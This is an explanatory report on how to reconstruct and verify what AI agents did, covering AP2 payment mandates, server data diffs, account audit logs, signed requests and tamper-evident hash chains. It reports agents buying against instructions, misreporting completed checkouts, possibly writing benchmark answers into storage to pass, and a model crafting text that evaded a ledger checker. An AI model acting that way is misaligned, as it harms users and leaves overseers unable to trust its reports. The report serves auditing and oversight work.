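Google has tried to build signed records into purchases by agents. It announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, on 16 September 2025 with more than sixty partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*. Google created the protocol because payment systems assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, and an agent breaks that assumption, according to the AP2 documentation.

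Version 0.2 of the specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes a purchase that the user approves in person. Suppose an agent is buying headphones for 40 dollars:

1. The merchant sends the agent a signed checkout listing what it is selling and the price.
2. The agent passes the details to a "trusted surface", an approval screen that must run on ordinary software without a language model.
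3. The user approves the purchase there, which produces two signed permissions called mandates. One lets the agent buy this checkout, and the other lets it pay.
4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the checkout it created and starts the payment.
6. The merchant returns a checkout receipt, and its payment processor returns a signed payment receipt.

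Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's checkout. A hash is a short value calculated from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text.

When the user will be absent, they approve "open" mandates in advance with limits, such as a maximum price, and the agent signs the final mandates with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check the purchase against the limits.

| Record | Who signs or issues it | What it covers |
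|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | The purchase and its price |
| Checkout mandate | The user, or the agent within limits that the user approved | Permission to buy |
| Payment mandate | The user, or the agent within limits that the user approved | Permission to pay |
| Checkout receipt | Merchant | Whether the merchant accepted the checkout mandate |
| Payment receipt | Merchant's payment processor | Whether the processor accepted the payment mandate |

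In a dispute, an examiner verifies the mandates, recalculates the hash of the checkout and checks that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If the merchant had later raised the price in its copy from 40 to 60 dollars, the hashes would not match. If everything matches, the records are evidence of what the user and each company saw.

The specification does not say how to resolve a dispute, how long companies must keep the records or how an examiner can obtain them. A bank may have the payment mandate but not the checkout mandate, which the agent or merchant holds, and version 0.2 defines no automatic way to request it. The specification also lets companies accept mandates based on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential. In that case, the evidence that the user consented depends partly on the company that runs the agent.

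In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway. The retailer, the payment service and the agent's provider may each have an accurate record, yet nothing links the charge to the task. A site may still accept a login permission from weeks earlier, while the instruction not to buy stays with the agent's provider. Luitel wants a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task, with limits that other companies' systems can check before each action.

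AP2's mandates meet part of this demand. A merchant that follows the rules must receive a checkout mandate before completing the sale, so an agent without one couldn't buy the shirt. But the agent writes the mandate's contents after working out what the user wants, and the specification doesn't cover how the agent works that out. If the agent misunderstood the request and the user approved the mandate without reading it carefully, the signatures would show that the user had authorised the purchase of the shirt. To find the mistake, an examiner would need the original instruction, which is in the agent's message log.

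The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill of July 2026 that Luitel discusses, would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

For browser agents, the larger gap is that AP2 covers only purchases made through it. An agent that clicks "Place order" on an ordinary website while logged in as the user produces no mandate. Operator bought Fowler's eggs this way. The two types of mandate are for buying and paying, so the refund rf_88 wouldn't have one either. According to AP2, the initial version supports payments that the merchant collects, such as credit and debit card payments, and bank transfers are among the planned additions.

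Other standards have begun to include AP2. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for exchanges between shops and agents, has an extension specifying where the mandates go in its messages. Under UCP's *AP2 mandates*, the agent platform's signature also covers the merchant's signature, tying the two together. Neither this extension nor the list of launch partners shows how many purchases produce these records, so an investigator shouldn't expect to find them.

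### Comparing the server's data before and after

Receipts and webhooks confirm changes that an investigator already knows to look for. An operator who controls the server can also search for unexpected ones, by copying the data before the agent starts, copying it again afterwards and listing the differences. On a test copy of the invented shop, the list for the refund might be:

```
orders/1042     status: paid -> refunded
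refunds/rf_88   new: 40 USD, succeeded
drafts/17       text changed
notices/77      dismissed: no -> yes
outbox/5120     new: refund email to customer
staff/6         last_active changed
```

The outbox entry shows the email. The last line may explain the binary POST that the analyst had to label "unknown", since no other request would obviously update a staff member's last-active time.

If the operator had made the second copy too early, at 14:03:10, it would have missed the email. A comparison also shows only the net result. If the agent created a discount code, a customer used it and the agent then deleted it, the code would appear in neither copy. The comparison also misses changes at other companies, such as the payment provider. On a live site, the list would include changes that other users made in the meantime, so the method works best on a copy of the site that only the agent uses.

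*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of comparison to grade agents on 112 tasks across 11 replicas of well-known sites, including Amazon, Gmail and Uber. For tasks that involve changing something, a program compares the site's data before and after the run with a list of expected values, and the agent passes only if every value matches. In one failure that Garg and colleagues describe, an agent had to put two items in a basket, missed the second because it clicked the wrong button, and went through checkout as if it had added both. Comparing the data reveals the missing item, whatever the agent reports.

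Like WebPageBench's sites, REAL's keep their data in the browser's storage, so REAL doesn't test whether a separate server did what the page showed. Testers can simulate some server problems with settings such as `error_booking_ride=true`, which makes a ride booking fail, and see whether the agent notices. Data kept in the browser is also weaker evidence, because REAL lets agents run their own scripts in the page, and an agent could in principle write the expected values into local storage that way without using the site.

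Garg and colleagues describe no check for changes outside the list of expected values, so an agent that also made unwanted changes could pass, as one could in WebPageBench and WebArena-Verified. A tester could look for such changes by hand in the full list of differences, which is available at the address `/finish`.

AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps through their programming interfaces, does test for unwanted changes. An agent can complete its task and still fail because it changed something the task didn't call for. The tester has to decide in advance which changes are acceptable. In the invented shop, a test that allowed only the refund and its email would fail every correct run, because the page's own script also dismisses the staff notice.

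## What do account activity records show, and how are they matched to a session?

Comparing a server's data before and after a run requires access to the server. Without it, someone who wants to know what an agent did in a Gmail account or with a credit card depends on what the company that runs the service chooses to log. These logs, called account activity records, show what happened in an account, who did it and when. They may be the only evidence left of a session that nobody recorded. But companies design them for security and bookkeeping, so an entry for a refund or an email rarely includes anything about the click that caused it.

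### Five services compared

Google Workspace is the version of Gmail, Drive and related services that Google sells to organisations. Google's *Data retention and lag times* lists the delay and storage period for each Workspace log. Microsoft's *Search the audit log* does the same for Purview, which covers Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other business services. The table compares these two with GitHub, Stripe and an ordinary card statement.

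| | Google Workspace | Microsoft Purview | GitHub | Stripe | Card statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical entries | Emails sent, files edited or shared, logins | The same, plus Teams activity | Changes to keys, access and settings | Payments, refunds, requests to Stripe's interface | Charges and refunds |
| Typical gaps | Printing a Google Doc | Mailbox events for some users | The text of comments | Whatever the shop does outside Stripe | The items bought |
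| Actor | User's address, with extra fields for some agents | User account, with an agent's ID if it has one | Username | Usually the shop's server | The card |
| Object | Message or document ID | Message, file or site | Repository, key or member | Stripe's ID, plus any number the shop adds | Merchant and amount |
| Time precision | Seconds | Seconds | Milliseconds in exports | Seconds | Usually the date |
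| Network address | Usually | Usually | Country by default; organisations can turn on addresses | In request logs, usually the shop's server | No |
| Delay | Minutes for Gmail and Drive, hours for some other logs | Typically 60 to 90 minutes for core services | Usually short | Usually seconds | Minutes for a pending charge, days for a final one |
| Kept for | Six months for most logs | 180 days, or a year with some licences | 90 days for a user, 180 for an organisation | 30 days for events fetched by program | Usually years |
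| Readers | Administrators with the audit privilege | Staff with an audit role | The user, or an organisation's owners | The shop's authorised staff | The cardholder and the bank |

An employee whose agent sent a strange email usually can't search the Workspace log and has to ask an administrator. People with free Gmail accounts don't get this log. The card statement for Fowler's eggs would show Instacart and the amount, but not what was bought or that an agent bought it.

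Storage periods can also vary within a service. If an agent adds an SSH key to a GitHub account, the user's security log records an entry named `public_key.create` and keeps it for 90 days. An organisation's log keeps code pushes for only seven days, so after that the investigator has to look for them in the repository's history.

### Entries that don't mean what they seem to

An analyst needs to know how Drive records actions before counting its log entries. According to Google's *Drive log events*, previewing a PDF produces a "Download" entry, so an agent that only looked at a contract can appear to have taken a copy. Copying a file within an organisation creates three entries, two for the new file and one for the original. Drive may also fetch files near the one the user is previewing, and it logs these fetches under a separate event name.

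Some important actions leave less evidence than others. Drive logs a download when an agent emails a Drive file from inside Google Docs, but not when it attaches the same file in Gmail. An investigator looking for a leaked contract therefore also needs the Gmail log, which has a field for the attachment's name.

According to Google's *Gmail log events*, administrators can search the Gmail log only for data in messages that nobody has deleted from Trash. If the agent sent an email, deleted it and emptied the Trash, a search might not find it.

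Network addresses need similar care, because Drive doesn't log them for people outside the organisation or for services that leave them out of their requests. A logged address may belong to a proxy or a virtual private network, according to Google's *Method*, the reference page for retrieving these logs with a program.

### A procedure for matching

An investigator with a network log and an activity record can work from the strongest link to the weakest:

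1. Look for a number that belongs to one object or transaction and appears in both records, such as a refund number or an email's message ID.
2. If there is none, look for a request identifier. Many servers put one in a response header and store the same value in their logs. An idempotency key or a trace header can serve the same purpose.
3. Failing that, compare the actor, action, object and time together. Accept a match only if all four fit and no other entry fits as well.
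4. List everything left over on both sides.

In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber works through a real example of the second step. In this scenario from May 2026, an agent used Graeber's account to email an outside address with the subject "Here is your invoice". The Purview entry gave the recipient, the subject and the result "Succeeded", along with a request identifier and a token identifier. Both identifiers also appeared in Microsoft's log of requests to its programming interface, which recorded the POST request that sent the email.

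Matching the Purview record to the request log corrected the sender's network address. Purview gave an address belonging to Microsoft, while the request log gave a different one, which the sign-in log confirmed. An investigator who relied on Purview alone would have looked for the sender in the wrong place. Purview does help establish the outcome, because the request log had only a 202 status, which means the request was accepted but not necessarily completed.

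The `SaveToSentItems` field in the Purview entry was set to false, so the user's Sent folder probably had no copy of the email. This makes the email a good example of an effect that someone could find in an audit log but nowhere on screen.

### Matching the refund

Suppose the agent in the invented shop worked in the browser of a staff member named Dana, and the shop's activity log has these entries:

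| Entry | Time | Actor | Action | Object | Network address | Request ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:03:10 | Dana | Refund requested | Order 1042, rf_88 | 203.0.113.7 | req_5c1 |
| 2 | 14:03:11 | Dana | Notice dismissed | Notice 77 | 203.0.113.7 | req_5c9 |
| 3 | 14:03:12 | System | Refund completed | rf_88 | None | None |
| 4 | 14:03:15 | System | Email sent | Order 1042 | None | None |
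| 5 | 14:03:40 | Dana | Refund requested | Order 1043, rf_90 | 198.51.100.20 | req_61f |

Entry 1 matches the refund POST because rf_88 is in both the entry and the recorded response. The call stack links that POST to step 7, so the investigator can follow the refund from the agent's click to the shop's log. Entry 2 matches the GET request for notice 77. If the recorder saved the response headers, the request IDs should confirm both matches.

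The browser's log has no separate request for entry 3 or entry 4. Entry 3 shares the refund number with entry 1. Entry 4 shares only the order number, which is weaker evidence of a match because the shop may send several emails about one order. The shop's mail system can show whether this email mentioned rf_88.

To trace the money, the investigator looks up rf_88 at the payment provider and finds the provider's number for it, pay_5501. The customer's card statement may contain neither number, in which case the investigator has to match the refund by the shop's name, the 40 dollars and a date that may be several days later. If the shop refunded the same customer another 40 dollars that week, the statement alone can't show which refund is which.

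### Clock differences

The shop's log records the refund at 14:03:10, more than two seconds after the browser received the response, probably because the two clocks differ. Entries matched by number can be used to estimate the difference.

The browser sent the refund request at 7.260 seconds past 14:03 and received the response at 7.610. If the server wrote entry 1 while handling the request, it did so between those two times. The log shows only whole seconds, so "14:03:10" could be any time from 10.000 up to 11.000 seconds past 14:03. The shop's clock is therefore ahead of the browser's by at least 10.000 − 7.610 = 2.390 seconds and at most 11.000 − 7.260 = 3.740 seconds.

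A second match narrows the range. Suppose the request to dismiss the notice went out at 8.400 and its response arrived at 8.520. Entry 2 then gives a difference between 11.000 − 8.520 = 2.480 and 12.000 − 8.400 = 3.600 seconds. The difference must fall within both ranges, so the shop's clock is between 2.480 and 3.600 seconds ahead.

That helps with requests that have no number to match. The binary POST left the browser at 8.700. If its response came at 8.790, an entry for it would fall between 11.180 and 12.390 on the shop's clock, so the log would show it at 14:03:11 or 14:03:12. The two entries at those times already belong to the notice and the completed refund, so the binary POST apparently has no entry.

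This calculation doesn't work for a service that writes its entries later, from a queue. Drive, for example, logs most events when they finish, so the entry for a large upload may come well after the click. Time zones cause larger errors. Purview shows times in UTC, while Google's console uses the time zone of the administrator's browser. An administrator in New York would see an email sent at 14:03 UTC in December listed at 09:03.

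### Entries that arrive late

A search made too soon can miss an entry that hasn't appeared yet. If an agent sends an Outlook email at 14:03 and the investigator searches Purview at 14:30, finding no entry is weak evidence that no email was sent. Entries typically take 60 to 90 minutes to appear, and Microsoft doesn't commit to a time. Google usually shows Gmail events within a couple of minutes, but Calendar events can take a couple of hours, and Google warns that some events take longer than the stated times or never appear.

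It makes sense to search soon after the session and again a day later, and to save both results with the time of each search. The second search should cover the whole period again, because entries added late carry the time of the event and can appear among those the investigator has already read. A program that fetches only events newer than the last one it retrieved would miss them.

How long records are stored also limits what they can show. If an agent signs up for a trial in January and the user questions a charge in August, most Workspace logs from January will be gone, though the card statement will still be available.

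### What is left over

After the matching, the investigator still has entry 5, the autosave and the binary POST. Unmatched items like these have several possible explanations:

| Left over | Possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Entry without a request | The user did it | Ask the user, and compare network addresses and devices |
| | Another session or agent did it | Compare session identifiers |
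| | A job on the server did it | Look for a system actor or a missing request ID |
| | The recorder missed the request | Check for other tabs, service workers and WebSockets |
| Request without an entry | The server refused it or failed | Read the response and fetch the object again |
| | The service doesn't log that action | Repeat the action on a test account |
| | The entry is late or has expired | Search again, and check the storage period |
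| | The entry has a different actor | Search by object instead of by user |

Entry 5 came from a different network address and matches nothing in the recorded session. Dana may have refunded order 1043 from a phone. The address alone doesn't prove that, because a laptop can change networks mid-session, but Dana would probably remember making a refund that afternoon.

Gmail's log records the type of client, such as web or Android, and an identifier for each mail session, which are better clues than an address. If 20 emails share the agent's session identifier and another email has a different one, that email probably didn't come from the agent's browser.

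Each Stripe event has a field for the request that caused it, which is empty when Stripe acted automatically, such as when it renewed a subscription. A renewal can still result from the agent's actions if the agent started the subscription a month earlier, so the investigator has to trace the subscription's ID back to the request that created it.

The shop's log has no entry for the autosave, although copies of the database taken before and after the run show that the draft changed. The shop evidently doesn't log drafts. Without the database copies, the missing entry could have looked like evidence that the save had failed. The simplest way to check whether the shop logs drafts is to edit one and see whether an entry appears.

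### Why the log names the user

Entries 1 and 5 both list Dana as the actor, although the agent made one refund and Dana may have made the other. The agent's actions were recorded as Dana's because it was using Dana's login cookie, and most services would do the same. If the agent runs on the user's computer, the network address and often the browser details also match the user's.

An agent hosted elsewhere is easier to spot because its requests come from a data centre. But requests from people on some company networks do too, and Graeber's example shows that the address in a log may belong to the service itself.

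Google has added fields to its logs for actions taken by an agent. One field records whether an agent took the action, as true or false, and others record the agent's name and ID. According to Google's *Workspace Studio log events*, the field for an agent's product so far supports only flows, which are automated tasks that users build in Google's Studio tool, with other agents to follow. Gmail and Drive log a flow's owner as the actor, so the extra fields distinguish the flow's actions from the owner's. An agent that clicks "Send" in a logged-in Gmail tab isn't a Studio flow, so a "false" in the true-or-false field is poor evidence that a person sent the email.

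Banks also have difficulty telling which actions were the agent's in the cases that Mills reported. If a bank couldn't tell at the time, an account activity record can't settle the question later. The harness's log is then the best evidence, and a user without one can only deny having taken the action.

### Giving the agent its own name

The simplest remedy is to give the agent its own account. If the shop creates one called "refund-agent", the log will show that name in entry 1 and Dana's in entry 5. The shop can also limit that account to refunds below 50 dollars. Each agent needs its own account, because two agents sharing one would be as hard to tell apart as Dana and the agent are now. Entry 1 will no longer show who gave the agent its task, so the harness has to record that.

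Gmail's delegation feature lets a user give another account access to a mailbox, and the log then records the owner in one field and the delegate in another. An agent with its own Workspace account could use delegation to work in Dana's mailbox, still by clicking on the page.

Where neither is possible, the agent can at least log in to the user's account separately, in its own browser profile. The user will still appear as the actor, but if the service logs session identifiers, the agent's session will have a different one. Someone has to write that identifier down at the time, since the log won't show which session was the agent's.

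With delegated credentials, the user grants the agent a limited permission, and the agent receives its own token instead of the user's cookie. In Graeber's case, the Purview entry contained both the agent's ID and the user's address, and the sign-in log listed the token's permissions, including sending email.

Reading such logs still takes some expertise. Red Canary, the security company that published Graeber's investigation, describes three ways an agent can act in Microsoft's system: on its own, through its own user account, or on behalf of a person. Microsoft marks agents in its logs, but their sign-ins may appear in any of four logs, depending on the permissions they use. No field directly records that an agent acted for a person. Graeber inferred this from two other fields after reproducing each arrangement and examining the resulting logs.

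These tokens are for programs that call a service's API directly. A browser agent that clicks "Send" on a web page normally uses the page's cookie, even if its developer also has a token. To get the clearer record, the developer would have to have the agent take risky actions through the API and use the browser for the rest.

### Signed requests

Separate accounts and tokens require each service to support them. Web Bot Auth, a proposal described in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), instead lets software identify itself to any website by signing its HTTP requests. The company behind the agent publishes a public key at a web address. The agent's software signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address in a header. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature and can log the address next to the user's name.

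With some long values shortened and line breaks added, a signed version of the refund request might be:

```
POST /api/orders/1042/refund
Host: shop.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:...:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796306587;expires=1796306647;
    keyid="...";tag="web-bot-auth"
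Signature: sig1=:...:
```

The parentheses list what the signature covers, which here is the method, the site, the path and a digest of the body. Nobody could change 40 dollars to 400 without invalidating it. But the draft only requires an agent to sign little more than the site's name, and anyone who obtained that signature could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired. The recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. For a log of refunds, the shop should ask for a signature that covers all four parts, which the draft permits.

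A valid signature proves that someone holding the published key signed those parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Showing that Dana permitted the refund would require separate evidence.

A signature doesn't show whether one of the agent's clicks caused a request, either. Like a step label that the harness adds to every request, it would also appear on the autosave request and on any request Dana causes while briefly taking over the agent's browser to correct a mistake.

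A missing signature is not evidence that a human sent the request, because signing is voluntary. Verification can also fail for harmless reasons, such as an outage at the address that hosts the keys. The draft therefore advises websites to distinguish "unverified" from "invalid", and a service that logs signatures should record the same distinction.

Web Bot Auth was not yet a standard in late 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the web's technical standards, had a working group on it, and Meunier and Major published the group's draft on 1 September. The group had aimed to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April, according to *web-bot-auth*, a guide to the protocol.

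Some companies already sign their agents' requests. OpenAI began doing so for ChatGPT agent in 2025. Cloudflare's first list of signed agents, in August of that year, also included Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an agent from the payments company Block. AWS added signing to AgentCore Browser as a preview a few months later. ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and AgentCore all run browsers on a company's servers, where the company can keep the private key secret. Signing is harder for an agent in a browser on the user's own machine, because a key stored there could be copied. This kind of agent also looks the most like its user in a log.

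### Amazon and Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in a US court over the assistant in its Comet browser, which can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon objected that Comet appeared as an ordinary Chrome browser and did not identify the agent. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

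ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's opinion, which describes the assistant taking screenshots on the user's computer, sending them to Perplexity's servers and receiving instructions on how to navigate the site. The requests to Amazon therefore come from the customer's own browser, so Amazon would have trouble distinguishing the assistant from a customer in its logs. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports that Perplexity argued in its appeal that the agent acts no differently from a person visiting the site with a browser.

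Amazon initially won a preliminary injunction from the district court, which found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*. An earlier case also favoured Amazon. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had shared their logins with that company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had previously applied that reasoning to AI agents.

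On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the judges as holding that when a user gives the agent a task on Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

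The lawsuit isn't over. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the August ruling decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claims, and sent the case back to the district court. For now, the court treats the user as the one who accessed the site, and a typical activity log records the same thing. This view concerns access under anti-hacking law and doesn't settle whether a customer asked for a particular purchase. A retailer that wants to know whether an agent placed the order still needs the agent to identify itself.

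## What makes these logs dangerous to keep, and how far can they be trusted?

A full recording of an agent's requests includes the login cookie that makes them look like the user's own. Anyone who copies the cookie from the log while the session is still valid may be able to act as the user without the password. Recordings can also contain passwords, private messages and access tokens. The risk is greater with a browser agent because one session may include the user's email, a shop and a bank.

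### The Okta breach

Okta handles logins for other organisations, and its support staff may ask a customer for a HAR file to diagnose a login problem. In 2023, an intruder got into the support system that stored these files. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), the company's account, reports that the intruder had access to files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of Okta's customers, from 28 September to 17 October. Some were HAR files containing session tokens, which work like login cookies. The intruder used these tokens to take over the sessions of five customers.

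Okta revoked the tokens in the stolen files and disabled the account the intruder had used. It also released an optional feature that makes administrators log in again if their network changes, so that a stolen token is less useful elsewhere. A follow-up from November 2023, Bradbury's *October Customer Support Security Incident*, announced that administrators' sessions would by default end after 12 hours, or after 15 minutes without activity. With such limits, any sessions in a week-old HAR file should have expired.

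Okta's *Sanitizing HTTP Traces* describes a tool that now cleans HAR files on the customer's side before they are uploaded. It replaces nearly all cookies with the first characters of a hash and cuts the signatures off security tokens. It doesn't try to remove information about the user, so Okta recommends recording with a test account.

Since 2024, Chrome has left cookies and authorization headers out of exported HAR files by default, though a setting allows users to include them, according to Chrome DevTools' *Export sanitized HARs by default*. GitLab's *Create HAR files* warns that session tokens may also be in a request's URL or body. For example, Chrome's export keeps the body of a login request to the login server Authelia, which contains the username and password.

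Some support teams also ask for the complete file. Posit's *What is a HAR file?* says its engineers need the missing headers in most cases and tells customers how to restore them. The safer default doesn't apply to Playwright's recordings, raw DevTools Protocol events or proxy logs, the records an agent's operator is most likely to keep.

### Removing secrets without losing the links

The recorder should remove secrets before it writes anything to disk, because a file may be backed up before anyone cleans it. A list of fields to keep is safer than a list of fields to remove. Okta's tool relies partly on a list of common names for sensitive fields, so it may miss a password in a field with an unusual name. *Redaction Processor* (2026) documents an OpenTelemetry component that deletes every field not on its list of fields to keep. The component can also record the names of the deleted fields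 so that a later reader knows they existed.

Deleting a cookie from the log removes the evidence of which session sent the request. Replacing the cookie with a hash preserves that evidence, because the same cookie always produces the same hash, and nobody can log in with the hash. OWASP's *V16*, the logging chapter of a widely used security standard, allows session tokens in logs only in hashed or masked form.

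An ordinary hash doesn't protect a value that is easy to guess. If the log contains the hash of a four-digit customer number, anyone can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. A keyed hash, or HMAC, mixes a secret key into the calculation, so someone without the key can't run this test. *Redaction Processor* recommends keyed hashes for values such as network addresses. The key must be stored separately from the log.

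Suppose the shop's response to the refund request also included the customer's email address. The stored entry might keep the following:

| Field | Original recording | Stored log |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:07.260 | Unchanged |
| Method and address | POST `/api/orders/1042/refund` | Unchanged |
| Login cookie | The working cookie | Keyed hash `7d1f...` |
| Other access tokens | The working tokens | Removed, with their names noted |
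| Posted data | 40 USD | Unchanged |
| Status and refund number | 202, rf_88 | Unchanged |
| Customer's email address | `lee@mail.example` | Keyed hash `c20a...` |
| Initiator | Call stack to `onRefundClick` | Unchanged |

An investigator can still use the call stack to trace this request to the click, and rf_88 to match it to the shop's activity log. The hashed cookie shows which other requests belonged to the same session.

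The posted data has to stay in the log because it contains the amount. The UK Home Office's *Securing application logging* recommends logging full message contents only outside live systems, and then only for the components under investigation. That is too strict for an operator who may have to explain a real refund. A reasonable compromise is to keep full bodies for requests that change state and drop them for reads. However, the recorder has to decide at capture, possibly before anyone knows what the request does. If the request's effect is unknown, as with the binary POST to `/rpc`, the recorder should keep the body encrypted until someone has identified it.

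Redaction makes the logs harder to match and check later. Only someone with the key can hash a session identifier from the shop's own log and compare it with the recorded value. A keyed hash also matches only exact values, so `Lee@mail.example` and `lee@mail.example` look like different customers unless the recorder converts both to lower case before hashing. Changing the key every month limits the harm if it leaks, but prevents anyone from using the hashes to match a trial sign-up in January to a charge in February. Without the response bodies of read requests, nobody can check whether the order list the agent loaded already showed order 1042 as refunded.

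Encryption avoids some of these losses. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log for AI agents that encrypts each event's contents with a separate key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the rest. The operator still has a master secret that unlocks everything, and has to protect it as carefully as the original cookies.

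### How a hash chain exposes changes

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has changed the log since the session. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry's content and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means joining the two, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. With invented, shortened hashes, the refund might look like this:

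| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click on "Refund" | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | POST asking for a refund of 40 dollars | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | Response 202 with rf_88 | 7c02 | e93b |

If someone changes 40 dollars to 400, the hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 5d18 and no longer matches the stored 7c02. Storing the new hash doesn't help, because entry 3 still depends on 7c02. To hide the change, the person has to recalculate every later hash.

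Anyone who controls the whole log file can rewrite all of it in moments, so another party should hold a copy of the latest hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on a system for authorising agents' actions, notes that only a copy held elsewhere can expose a complete rewrite. Signing each entry also stops anyone without the recorder's private key from producing valid replacements, but the recorder itself can still sign a false entry.

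A chain can remain verifiable after redaction if its designers plan for it. In *aiAuthZ*'s design, the chain covers a hash of each message instead of the stored message, so the operator can erase old messages and the chain will still verify. If a message is easy to guess, such as "refund 40 dollars", its hash should include a random value that the operator erases along with the text.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their log of 10,000 events by editing or deleting an entry at each of ten positions. The chain linking the entries exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, but it missed both changes to the final entry because no later entry depended on it. The system exposed all twenty changes once it also sealed the events in batches of 100, each with a summary hash. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a similar gap. Its log exposed changed and forged entries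 but not entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be.

These protections add little time to a browser agent's step, which usually takes seconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for plain text logging. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports about 44,600 chained events per second on one processor core, or about 22 microseconds each, which is 93 times as long as adding an unprotected event to a list in memory.

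### Valid chains with missing entries

A chain can also lose its newest entries by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent may carry out an action and stores each decision in a chain. In one setup, the service could answer before its database had saved the record to disk. When Shaw crashed the database in five runs, seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared, but every chain still passed verification.

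Shaw then made the service wait for the disk write to finish before answering. Across 70 runs with crashes, network failures, full storage and other faults, clients sent 155,946 requests, and every decision they received was in the chain. Shaw could establish this only by comparing the chain with the clients' own lists of requests and answers.

A browser agent's harness follows the same rule if it finishes writing each step to disk before it clicks. Such an entry proves only that a click was planned. In Shaw's runs, 287 decisions reached the chain although the client never got an answer, so an auditor who counted them as completed actions would have overcounted.

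The hardest problem is a recorder that writes something false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding agent. They made aider's harness omit the model's reply in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model had never produced in 14 others, and the chain verified in all 28.

Records also lose content when nobody interferes with them. Dai and colleagues ran another coding agent, SWE-agent, as released. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, its records lacked tool calls the model had made. The harness had refused those calls and saved neither the model's reply nor the refusal. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

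### Why a second record-keeper helps

Dai and colleagues found the missing calls by comparing the harness's record with a separate ledger kept outside the harness. The ledger recorded the messages between the harness and the model, the programs the harness started, and the files it changed. Events that appeared only in the ledger had been left out of the harness's record, and events that appeared only in the harness's record had been invented or altered.

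In the strictest test, with the rules fixed before the runs, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. The check for inventions and changes raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Claude Sonnet 5, reading closely but without the ledger, flagged only 49% of a separate set of 115 altered records. All these tests used coding agents, so the rates may not carry over to browser sessions.

Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules of a program that checked text against a ledger, and asked it to add text that the program would fail to detect. The model succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence, because the program checked only whether the sentence appeared anywhere in the ledger. If a network log were compared with a shop's records in the same way, two refund entries would pass when only one refund was real. Each entry in one log should therefore match only one entry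 in the other.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example. The signature on an agent's log is valid, and the log lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The gateway's record proves that the fourth email went out, but another record is needed to show who sent it.

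How far the comparison can be trusted depends on how independent the record-keepers are. If the harness log and the network log are on the same computer, one administrator can change both. Someone would need help from several organisations to falsify the 40-dollar refund in the harness log, the shop's log and the payment provider's records. Agreement between two records is also weak evidence if one is based on the other, as when an agent makes a mistaken booking and then enters it in a calendar.

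Okta's investigation shows how an outside record can help a company find evidence already in its own log. Okta missed the intruder's downloads for 14 days. Its support system created one type of entry when someone opened a file from a support case and another when they opened it from the Files tab, and the investigators had concentrated on the first type. On 13 October, BeyondTrust, a customer that had reported suspicious activity, gave Okta a network address the intruder had used. Okta searched for the address and found the other entries.

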